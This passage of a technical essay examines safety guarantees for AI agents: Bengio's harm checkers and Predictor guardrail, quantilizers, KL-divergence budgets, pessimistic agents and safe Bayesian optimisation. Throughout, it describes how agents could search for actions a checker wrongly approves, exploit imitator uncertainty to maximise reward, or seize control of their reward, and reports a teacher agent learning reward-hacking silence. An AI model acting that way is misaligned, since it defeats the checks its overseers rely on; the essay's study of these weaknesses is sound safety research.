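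More seriously, the errors were concentrated on the most dangerous arm. At large values of α, the checker usually underestimated this arm's risk, which is always 50%. The high overall frequency came from safer arms. A risk of 0.001% is easy to overestimate, because almost any doubt about the arm's average reward raises the estimate. The checker can avoid underestimating a risk of 50% only if the set contains a list in which that arm is at least as dangerous as it really is.

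If a checker were right about nine of ten arms and wrong about the deadliest one, it would be right 90% of the time for an agent that chose arms with equal probability. An agent that seeks reward would choose the deadliest arm more often, because that arm gives the highest reward. The average over all actions therefore makes such a checker look safer than it is. A better test would measure how often the checker allows actions whose true risk is above $C$.

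### From exact probabilities to a trained predictor

The bandit has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can check them all. A checker for the real world would have to approximate both the posterior and the search for the most alarming plausible theory. Bengio suggests training neural networks to do this. He points out that their estimates could approach the exact posterior with more computing power, without needing unlimited data. That would be an unusual advantage, since in the scenarios that worry him, more computing power usually makes AI systems more dangerous. But more computing power would not help if the exact posterior were misleading.

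More data may not eliminate overcaution either. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories could fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. If such a theory is wrong only about actions nobody has tried, it can keep causing the check to reject them until someone tries one.

The agent can also exploit the approximation by searching for an action the checker misjudges. This can't defeat an exact checker as long as the truth stays in the set, because Proposition 4.5 covers every possible action at once, but a trained checker has no such guarantee. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous but wrongly approved. An agent that proposed actions at random would rarely find one. But an agent that searched through 100,000 actions for the one with the highest reward that passes would find about ten, and it would choose one of them if dangerous actions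 bring the most reward, as they do in the bandit. Bengio lists this as an open problem.

A checker's estimates may also be unreliable for scenarios to which it assigns almost zero probability, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies this possible gap and recommends rejecting proposals based on such scenarios. It also suggests using a second checker to guard the first, although two checkers with the same training might make the same mistakes.

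In 2026, Bengio and colleagues took a different approach to errors in a trained checker. Their log-odds guardrail uses estimates from a neural network called the Predictor. LawZero, the research organisation developing the Predictor, says in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the network is trained to estimate whether statements are true, not to predict the next word. The guardrail's threshold is also called α, but it does not define a set of theories.

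This guardrail's Predictor approximates the posterior average, like the averaging checker in the bandit experiment, and no longer searches for the most alarming plausible theory. The 2026 theorem therefore measures safety by the posterior probability of harm, not the true probability. In the committee example, an ideal Predictor would output 5.9% even if the tenth expert were right.

The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded answers would together raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. It groups all possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let $K$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most $K\cdot R$. For example, if at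 most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous before training, and training increases this share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

The argument depends on whether $R$ and $K$ are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They expect $K$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and $R$ to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might harm 100 people by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. If a guardrail had an independent 1% chance of approving each reply, the probability of it approving all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

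They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors can have a common cause. If the Predictor misjudges one style of manipulation, it may approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the probability would be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20000}$. An agent that searches for replies the guardrail wrongly approves can also use separate errors to carry out a harmful plan, even if the Predictor has no goals of its own. The theorem doesn't cover such adversarial queries.

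LawZero's announcement describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The 2024 theorem does limit honest mistakes that arise when a plausible danger doesn't show up in the average, if the checker can compute the plausible set exactly and α is small enough.

Checking answers one at a time leaves a further gap, because many small increases in risk can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total increase within its limit. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers. With a total budget of 1 for 1,000 answers, each could raise the log-odds by only 0.001, which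 would move a risk of 1% to about 1.001%. Running the system for longer on the same budget lowers the limit for each answer.

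## Staying close to a trusted policy: quantilizers and KL budgets

A guardrail needs an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm. A designer without such an estimate may still know someone who does the job acceptably, and can limit how far the agent departs from that person's policy. The maximum departure allowed is then the caution parameter. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the designer measures departure, and on whether the agent has the trusted policy itself or only a learned imitation of it.

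### The best one per cent

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base policy, such as the choices of a human expert, ranks the possible actions by expected reward, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the institute where she worked, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

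Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of a million trading plans, and only the most profitable one crashes the market. A system that maximises profit always picks that plan. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans. Its probability of causing a crash is one in ten thousand, compared with one in a million for the trader.

The general bound takes two lines. Let $D(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The quantilizer keeps a fraction $q$ of the base probability and scales it up by $1/q$, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that an action does, then

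$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most $1/q$. This bound doesn't require the designer to define the harm or the agent to predict it. If the base policy's expected harm is at most $k$ and the designer tolerates expected harm of up to $\delta$, any $q$ of at least $k/\delta$ keeps the agent within that limit. This is easier to check than the condition on $\beta$ in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, because $k$ depends on a person's conduct, while that condition depends on the prior weight of an unknown environment. But confirming a harm rate of one in a million from a person's record would take millions of observations.

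No other rule has a better guarantee of this type. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that if an agent makes some action $t$ times as likely as the base policy does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and expected harm would then grow by a factor of $t$. Among policies that respect a given limit $t$, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward, because it makes the best actions $t$ times as likely as the base policy does and drops the rest.

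The derivation requires that harm is never negative. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The person does no harm on average, but a quantilizer that happens to prefer the costly half does 1,000 units of harm every time. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

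Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a reward that differed from the real goal. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the reward exploited it and did worse on the real goal than the quantilizers. With $q=0.01$ the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This result is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much worse than the base policy a quantilizer can do but doesn't guarantee that it will do better. These quantilizers were also neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

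### Harm that takes several steps

The trader's bound applies to a single choice. Suppose a crash requires three particular moves on three successive days, and the trader makes each one independently with probability 1%. The trader then causes a crash in one in a million three-day periods. If each of those moves is the most profitable one available that day, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% every day is certain to make all three. The factor of 100 multiplies each day, so it can reach a million over three days.

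The designer can avoid this by assuming that each day's harm depends only on that day's action, an assumption that excludes the three-day crash. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend quantilization to problems with many steps, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

The quantilizer can also choose just once, from the top 1% of whole careers. Its chance of causing a crash over its entire lifetime is then at most 100 times the trader's, but it performs no better than a typical member of the best 1% of traders. If the trader would cause a crash in one career out of fifty, the bound on the agent's crash probability is 200%, which guarantees nothing. A quantilizer amplifies its base policy's faults as well as its merits, so the base has to be far safer than the agent needs to be.

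### A budget for departures

A limit on KL divergence, the distance measure used in the gauge example, gives the agent more freedom. For a proposed policy π and a base policy β (here a policy, not Cohen and Hutter's parameter), $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ is the average of $\ln(\pi(a)/\beta(a))$ over the actions that π takes, in units called nats. If the agent always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, so making a one-in-a-hundred action certain uses 4.6 nats. Over many steps, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A designer can therefore set a budget for the agent's whole lifetime. The agent can copy the base policy most of the time, which adds no divergence, and use the budget where a departure brings the most reward.

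If the proposed policy gives any positive probability to an action the base policy never takes, the average includes a division by zero and the divergence is infinite. Any finite budget therefore excludes everything impossible under the base policy. Corollary 12 of Cohen and Hutter has a similar aim. Other measures of distance lack this property. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability moves between outcomes, so a limit of 0.01 allows an agent to take a forbidden action 1% of the time.

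For events that are merely rare, a KL budget protects much less than a quantilizer. Since a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes no action more than 100 times as likely, its divergence from the base is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The reverse doesn't hold. If an event has probability $p$ under the base policy, a budget of $b$ nats allows any probability $r$ for which

$$r\ln\frac rp+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}\;\le\;b.$$

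With $p$ equal to one in a million and $b=4.6$, $r$ can be as high as 38%, compared with the quantilizer's limit of 0.01%. The divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, and the logarithm of a million is only 13.8, so the agent can use nearly its whole budget on one rare event.

### The base policy is an imitation

A language model starts out as a predictor of mostly human-written text. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from feedback, the developer then trains it to earn reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from that predictor. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty protects much less than it seems to, because the predictor only imitates the people the developer trusts.

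The divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and two policies can both be close to a third but infinitely far from each other. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. The trusted policy never chooses heads, and the imitation chooses heads with probability 0.5%. The divergence from the trusted policy to the imitation is $-\ln 0.995$, or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of 0 from it. But the agent sometimes chooses heads, which the trusted policy never does, so its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

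More data helps only slowly. Suppose a person has turned left 1,000 times out of 1,000, and a Bayesian imitator started with a uniform prior over the person's probability of turning right. The imitator still gives a right turn a probability of 1 in 1,002, so an agent that turns right uses 6.9 nats of its KL budget. After a million left turns, a right turn would use 13.8 nats, so a thousand times as much data only doubles the budget needed for something the person may never do. A quantilizer would have the same difficulty, since at $q=0.01$ it could take the 1-in-1,002 action about 10% of the time.

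### Copies that wait for something new

In an unfamiliar situation, the price may hardly rise with data at all. Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper concerns an ideal imitator ξ that considers every program for predicting what the demonstrators do, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the prior $2^{-\ell}$. The theorem takes any event $E$ that happens for the first time, and any target value $v$ below the best that the agent could expect from then on. There is then a policy π whose expected value exceeds $v$ and whose divergence from ξ, over all the remaining steps, is at most

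$$\big(K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\big)\,\ln 2 .$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for something, $U$ is the utility function that the agent maximises, $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. (The published statement divides by the logarithm of 2 where the proof multiplies, which makes the bound looser but no less true.)

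The proof uses the same device as the zero-reward copies, with the opposite effect:

1. For every program in the imitator's class there is a second program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens. After that, it predicts that the demonstrator will follow π, a policy that it finds by searching for one with an expected value above $v$.
2. The addition takes Δ bits of code, where Δ is the sum in the large brackets above. The second program therefore has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior of the first.
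3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their posteriors.
4. Adding up over all programs, the versions that switch to π hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior when $E$ happens.
5. From then on, ξ gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that π gives it. The divergence of π from ξ is therefore at most $\Delta\ln 2$.

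If Δ is 100 bits, the agent needs a one-time budget of 69 nats, however long it acts afterwards. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation to someone who checked the divergence action by action.

The pessimistic agent held back because no evidence could rule out that a novel action would end all reward. Here, uncertainty has the opposite effect, because no evidence can rule out that the demonstrators would start maximising reward once something new happened. This allows the agent to do so, even though the demonstrators never would.

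The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget. An agent that finds the best policy within its budget will then do at least as well, by its own estimate. This is dangerous if we also assume that policies with nearly maximal reward are unsafe. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with earlier arguments that a very successful agent would try to seize control of its own reward. If the reward perfectly described what people want, these policies would be harmless.

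### How soon something new happens

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that simple unprecedented events run out extremely slowly as training data increases. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time.

The proof uses the event "it is now step $T$", which happens once and needs a program only slightly longer than the shortest description of $T$. Some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions, so a simple event always lies ahead, though it may be very far ahead. The agent doesn't have to wait for such a number. Any step number up to a trillion can be written in at most 40 bits, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends, so the clock alone supplies a new event at every step that takes about 30 nats to describe.

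The authors describe their theorem as independent of the amount of training data, apart from the growing complexity of new events. That is slightly too strong, because the term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ depends on the history. The effect is small because, for a target of at least half the best value, $v\,\xi(h)$ can be a power of two, and the number of bits needed to describe its exponent grows roughly like the logarithm of the history's length.

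The larger reservation is that no computer can run the ideal imitator, and a trained network might not assign any probability to the demonstrator switching to maximising reward at step 1,000,000. Cohen and colleagues regard the ideal imitator as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and suggest that a fault in it is a reason for caution as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

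### Silence as a teaching method

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the best available predictors. An agent played a teacher in a written dialogue with a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy for the teacher. A small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's lines was. Each dialogue ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

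A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a total KL budget for the dialogue, which they set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. If the teacher's line was empty, the student tended to reply with an empty line, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few replies. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the dialogue. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget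 moving towards the same pattern, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of dialogues. The table shows the share of comparisons each teacher won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Teachers compared | Better | More complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
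| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The researchers retrained the agents on dialogues of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore did not indicate good behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

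These results come from six training runs, three for each budget. The researchers discarded a seventh run, with a budget of 10 nats, as insufficiently optimised because its agent earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a strong optimiser does with its budget, but it means the experiment can't show how often ordinary training finds the silent strategy.

The argument behind Theorem 1 has four steps: (1) an imitator gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, (2) an agent can exploit this, (3) policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions, and (4) an imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. The experiment didn't test the third step. Silence probably earns the most reward available here, but its simplicity doesn't come from that. A search for the best policy, by contrast, has a short description in any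 environment, and Mixtral showed no sign of predicting such a search.

The experiment also did not measure how far the agent had moved from real human dialogue. The researchers argue that a budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and that probably fewer than 1 in 22,000 real conversations include a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a plausible guess, but they did not count such conversations in the training data.

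### Whether developers still use the penalty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. Its abstract still describes all current cutting-edge language models as agents with KL regularisation to a predictive base policy. That description dates from 2024 and isn't evidence about how developers trained the frontier models of 2026. It is unclear whether those models still have such a penalty and, if so, how strong it is.

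It also matters which policy the penalty measures distance from. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* distinguishes a limit on the distance from a fixed baseline from a limit on the distance from the policy just before each update. The second limit makes training stable but doesn't keep the agent near a trusted policy. Suppose each update raises the odds of some action by 10%, which produces a KL divergence of at most 0.002 nats from the previous policy. After 100 updates, an action that started with a probability of one in 10,000 has a probability of 58%. The divergence from the original policy is then about 4.7 nats, although the divergences of the individual updates add up to less than 0.2.

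### An imitator that underestimates every action

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the 2022 paper in which an imitator learned to choose restaurants. The cautious imitator uses α to select a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, by the same rule that selects the theories in the run-time check. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

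For example, suppose the set contains three models of a driver:

| | Brake | Steer | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | |
| Model 3 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |

If the three models are equally probable, an ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns acceleration the average of their probabilities, 0.05, and an agent with a KL budget of 3 nats could accelerate. The cautious imitator assigns acceleration probability 0, so no finite budget allows it, even if the agent doesn't know that Model 1 is the right one.

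The demonstrator's true policy μ must be among the models and must stay in the set. As with the true theory in the run-time check, it always stays there with probability at least $1-\delta$ if α is less than δ times its prior $w(\mu)$. The imitator updates its models only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so the agent's own behaviour can't count as evidence of what the demonstrator might do.

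While μ is in the set, the cautious imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Since a smaller number in the denominator makes the divergence larger, every policy π satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper shows that a policy that stays within a budget measured against the imitator also stays within the same budget measured against the real demonstrator, which closes the gap in the coin example. The paper summarises the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

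The agent must be able to ask for help or refuse to act. If the models disagreed so much that 10% of the probability was left over at every step, an agent that always had to act would use at least 0.105 nats per step and exhaust a 20-nat budget within 190 steps.

For the imitator acting alone, the 2022 work bounds the need for help. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal A|$ actions, then

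$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\mu)}+12\Big).$$

Because the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, but it may still ask infinitely many times. For example, if $\theta_t$ fell like $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, while the number of requests would grow without limit. A decline as slow as $t^{-1/4}$ would violate the bound.

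The bound is finite but very large. With two actions, a prior of 1/1,000 for the true policy and an α of $10^{-5}$, it is about $5\times10^{19}$. It therefore allows the imitator to ask for help at every step for that many steps, which would take more than a trillion years at one step per second. The imitator can need far less help than the bound allows. In the restaurant example, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the imitator needed help about 487 times. The authors call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. The bound also doesn't cover an agent that maximises reward within a KL budget. Such an agent might steer into situations where the models disagree, and would then need more help than the imitator alone.

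Theorem 4 also can't make a KL budget stricter than it would be with a perfect copy of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a budget of 4.6 nats still allows the agent a chance of up to 38%. The inequality behind the theorem would also apply to a quantilizer. As long as the true policy remained in the set, an agent that never gave a course of action more than 100 times its probability under $\nu_\alpha$ would never give it more than 100 times its probability under the demonstrator's policy. The chance that the agent itself carried out the disaster would then be at most one in ten thousand.

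## From the theorem to a system that can be built

Nobody can run the pessimistic agent with a rich model class. Cohen and Hutter call it tractable only when the class is very simple. They hope that practical approximations will preserve its safety in practice, "or perhaps even in theory". Whether an approximation does depends on which part of the agent it replaces, because the proof holds only if some parts are exact, but allows errors in others.

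| Part of the ideal agent | What a real system might use | Step of the proof that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | a trained network, or a sample of models | the truth and its zero-reward copy keep a fixed ratio, and Ville's inequality limits how far the truth can fall |
| Complete top set | ten or a hundred models | the copy is in the set whenever its posterior is above $1-\beta$ |
| Exact minimum over the set | a search for a model in which the plan goes badly | a policy's worst-case value is no higher than its value in the copy |
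| Planning over all futures | a short horizon, or learned estimates of value | a policy that causes the event now has a worst-case value of exactly 0 |
| Mentor always on call | a refusal, or a fixed fallback policy | somebody other than the agent acts when every option has value 0 |

The theorem still holds after the last replacement because a fixed fallback policy can count as the mentor. However, its guarantee doesn't protect against anything the fallback does.

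### The algorithm in the appendix

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent to within any chosen error ε. It first approximates the posterior. Bayes' rule divides each model's weight by the sum of all the weights, and no computer can finish that sum for infinitely many models. The algorithm therefore checks models in order of prior probability and tracks the total prior of those it hasn't checked. A model's weight never exceeds its prior, so the unchecked models can add at most this total to the sum. If the models checked so far have a total weight of 0.20 and the rest have a total prior of 0.01, the full sum lies between 0.20 and 0.21. A model with weight 0.10 then has a posterior between 0.476 and 0.5. The algorithm keeps checking models until it is certain which ones belong to the top set. Because that set is exact, every step of the safety proof that concerns the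 posterior still holds.

The computation required is enormous. In the pump example, each slow run has two equally likely results, so after 100 slow runs the true environment has assigned the actual results a probability of $2^{-100}$. If its prior is $2^{-50}$ and $1-\beta$ is $8.5\times10^{-24}$, as before, and it has most of the posterior, the algorithm can't determine the top set with certainty until the unchecked models have a total prior below about $2^{-226}$. If a program of $\ell$ bits has prior $2^{-\ell}$, the algorithm has to check every program of up to 226 bits, and each further slow run adds another bit to that limit. It can't skip the long programs, because one that lists the 100 results fits them perfectly and might outrank the true environment.

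Planning takes at least as much computation. The algorithm looks ahead only until the discount factor has shrunk later rewards below ε, which for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 takes 459 steps. With two actions and two possible results per step, the algorithm evaluates all of the roughly $10^{276}$ futures of that length.

The algorithm also differs from the agent's definition by taking a new minimum at every step, which makes it more cautious. The definition takes a policy's worst-case value from a single model for the whole future, whereas the algorithm's worst case can switch models along the way. Suppose one model predicts rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another predicts 0, 1, 0, 1. Each model alone gives a patient agent a value of about one half, but the step-by-step minimum is always 0, so the agent hands over to its mentor.

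The safety proof still holds with both the repeated minimum and the shorter horizon, because an action that causes the event still has a value of exactly 0 if the zero-reward copy is in the set. The proof that the agent eventually does as well as its mentor uses the original definition, so it would have to be redone for this version.

### Estimates that are never exactly zero

A practical agent would more likely get its values from a neural network, and a network might output 0.003 where the true value is 0. The zero condition is then not met, so the agent takes whichever option the network overestimates most, possibly the one that floods the village, instead of asking its mentor.

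A margin would fix this. Suppose every estimate of a worst-case value is within $e$ of the true value, and the agent acts for itself only if its best estimate is above $e$. While the copy is in the top set, the estimate for a policy that causes the event is then at most $e$, so the agent never acts on it. The agent would, however, ask for help more often. If rewards never fall below 0.05, a familiar policy has a true value of at least 0.05 and an estimate of at least $0.05-e$, which is guaranteed to exceed $e$ only if $e$ is below 0.025.

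The difficulty is knowing $e$. The limit has to hold for actions that nobody has tried, and the network has had no examples of those to learn from.

### How the copies get lost

An approximate posterior is harder to repair. A system might sample models from the posterior and take the worst case over the sample. In the earlier derivation with a 20-bit check, the zero-reward copies for an event together had at least $2^{-20}$ of the posterior. If they have exactly that share, a sample of 1,000 models has about a 0.1% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 4.8 million models. Adding a copy by hand would require knowing which event to guard against.

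Small errors in the updates also add up. If each approximate update reduces the copy's weight relative to the truth's by 0.1%, the ratio, which exact updating would preserve, falls to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original value after 10,000 steps. Ville's inequality is similarly sensitive, because it requires the gambler's game to be fair at every step. If the game raises his average wealth by only 0.1% per step, that average grows about 22,000-fold over the same period, and the inequality then guarantees nothing useful. A system that deletes its least probable models to save memory may permanently lose the copy in a single step.

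### An adversary in place of the minimum

Cohen suggested replacing the minimum over models with an adversary, a second program that receives the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the plan. This avoids storing millions of models, because the adversary has to find only one, and only when the agent proposes a plan.

When the adversary finds a damning model, another program can check that the model is simple and fits the history. But a search that finds nothing may have missed such a model, and the proof requires that the agent never overlook the copy. As with the trained checker discussed earlier, the agent can also search through many plans until it reaches one on which the adversary fails.

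The adversary also needs a limit on how far-fetched its models may be. Without one, it can object to any plan with the model "everything continues as before until someone carries out exactly this plan, and then reward stops". For a plan with 100 arbitrary yes-or-no decisions, that model is about 100 bits longer than the original. An adversary allowed only 20 extra bits couldn't use it, but could still object to the first fast run of a pump if a 20-bit program can recognise such a run. The allowance is also a caution parameter, and choosing it raises the same questions as choosing β.

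In his 2023 thesis, Cohen looked for a faster way to estimate uncertainty with Gaussian processes, because both his pessimistic agents, the reinforcement learner and the imitator, need good uncertainty estimates. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from measured points and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard computation takes time proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of data points. Cohen devised a version whose time grows like $n\log n$ and whose memory use grows like $n$. For a million points, this reduces $10^{18}$ operations to about 20 million, ignoring constant factors. He reports that it clearly outperformed a common group of fast approximations on regression benchmarks. His method makes the standard deviations faster to compute, but they support a safety theorem only if they are large enough, which engineers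 have already tried to ensure.

### Tuning a machine without breaking it

An engineer who tunes a robot's controller wants to find the best settings without trying any that would wreck the robot. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to pick each new setting. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, adds a safety rule. It starts from settings the engineer knows are safe, and tries a new setting $x$ only if the model implies that its performance $f(x)$ will be at least a threshold $h$.

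After $t$ trials, the Gaussian process gives each setting $x$ a predicted performance $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$. SafeOpt assumes that the true performance lies in the interval

$$\mu_t(x)\pm\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The number $\beta_t$ is the caution parameter. It is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's β, except that a larger value of either makes the system more cautious. SafeOpt also uses a known limit $L$ on how steeply performance can change. If the lower end of a setting's interval is 0.8, the safety threshold is 0.5 and $L$ is 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.15 of that one is safe. Among the safe settings, the algorithm tries the most uncertain one that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region.

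If $\beta_t$ is large enough, the intervals contain the true function at every setting and every time with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the machine probably never tries an unsafe setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss several formulas for such a value. One of them, in the common case where the assumed noise variance λ is below 1, is

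$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac1\lambda K_t\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

Here $R$ describes the size of the measurement noise, and the matrix $K_t$ records how closely the model links the settings tried so far. The engineer can estimate or compute everything in $\beta_t$ except $B$, which must be at least as large as the norm of the unknown function. If $R=\sqrt\lambda$ and δ = 0.01, then $\beta_t$ is $B$ plus about 3 before any data is collected. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) covers the case without noise, in which $\beta_t=B$ is enough and safety is certain.

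### The norm of an unknown function

The norm measures how much a function varies relative to the model's kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two settings are linked. A single sharp drop in performance between neighbouring settings can make the norm very large. Suppose performance falls from 1 at one setting to −1 at another. If the kernel gives the two settings a correlation of 0.5, the norm is at least 2. If they are closer together, with a correlation of 0.99, it is at least 14, and at 0.9999 it is at least 141.

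Danger tends to lie where a small change in a parameter causes a large change in behaviour. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number $a$ at each step. With $a=0.9999$ the state shrinks towards zero, and with $a=1.0001$ it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, a state that started at 1 is about 0.00005 in the first case and 22,000 in the second. An engineer who has tried only values below 1 has not seen this growth. The smoothest curve through the data has the smallest norm of any function through those points, so estimates of the true function's norm based on that curve tend to be too low.

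The bound $B$ thus has the same role as the copy's prior in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. It determines how cautious the system must be, and it depends on how the unknown function behaves in the unexplored region. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Guessing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals may become so wide that the algorithm can't certify any new setting, and because nobody knows what counts as very large for an unknown function.

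### What engineers did instead

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the valid $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb. Published systems used a constant value of 2, 3 or 4. These values often worked, but the theorem no longer applied to the systems that used them.

To find out how often a constant of 2 fails, the researchers generated 100 functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 random data sets of 100 noisy measurements, with inputs between 0 and 1, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each. They tested the fits on inputs from −2 to 2, a range that includes points far from any data. In an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 fits, the true function fell outside the interval at some point. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the constant failed much more often for some functions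 than for others.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, each time from a random safe start, and counted the runs that tried an unsafe setting:

| How the researchers set $\beta_t$ | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| constant 2 | 2,862 |
| valid formula with the true norm | 0 |
| valid formula with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |

The tolerated failure probability in the last two rows was 1%, or 100 runs. With the wrong norm, the formula gave more than thirteen times as many failures, even though everything else in it was correct. This shows that the missing premise matters in a simple case that otherwise suits the method, though one artificial function can't show how often real machines would fail. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter account by Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), concludes that nobody can currently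 ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms while it depends on such a bound.

### Other premises for the same guarantee

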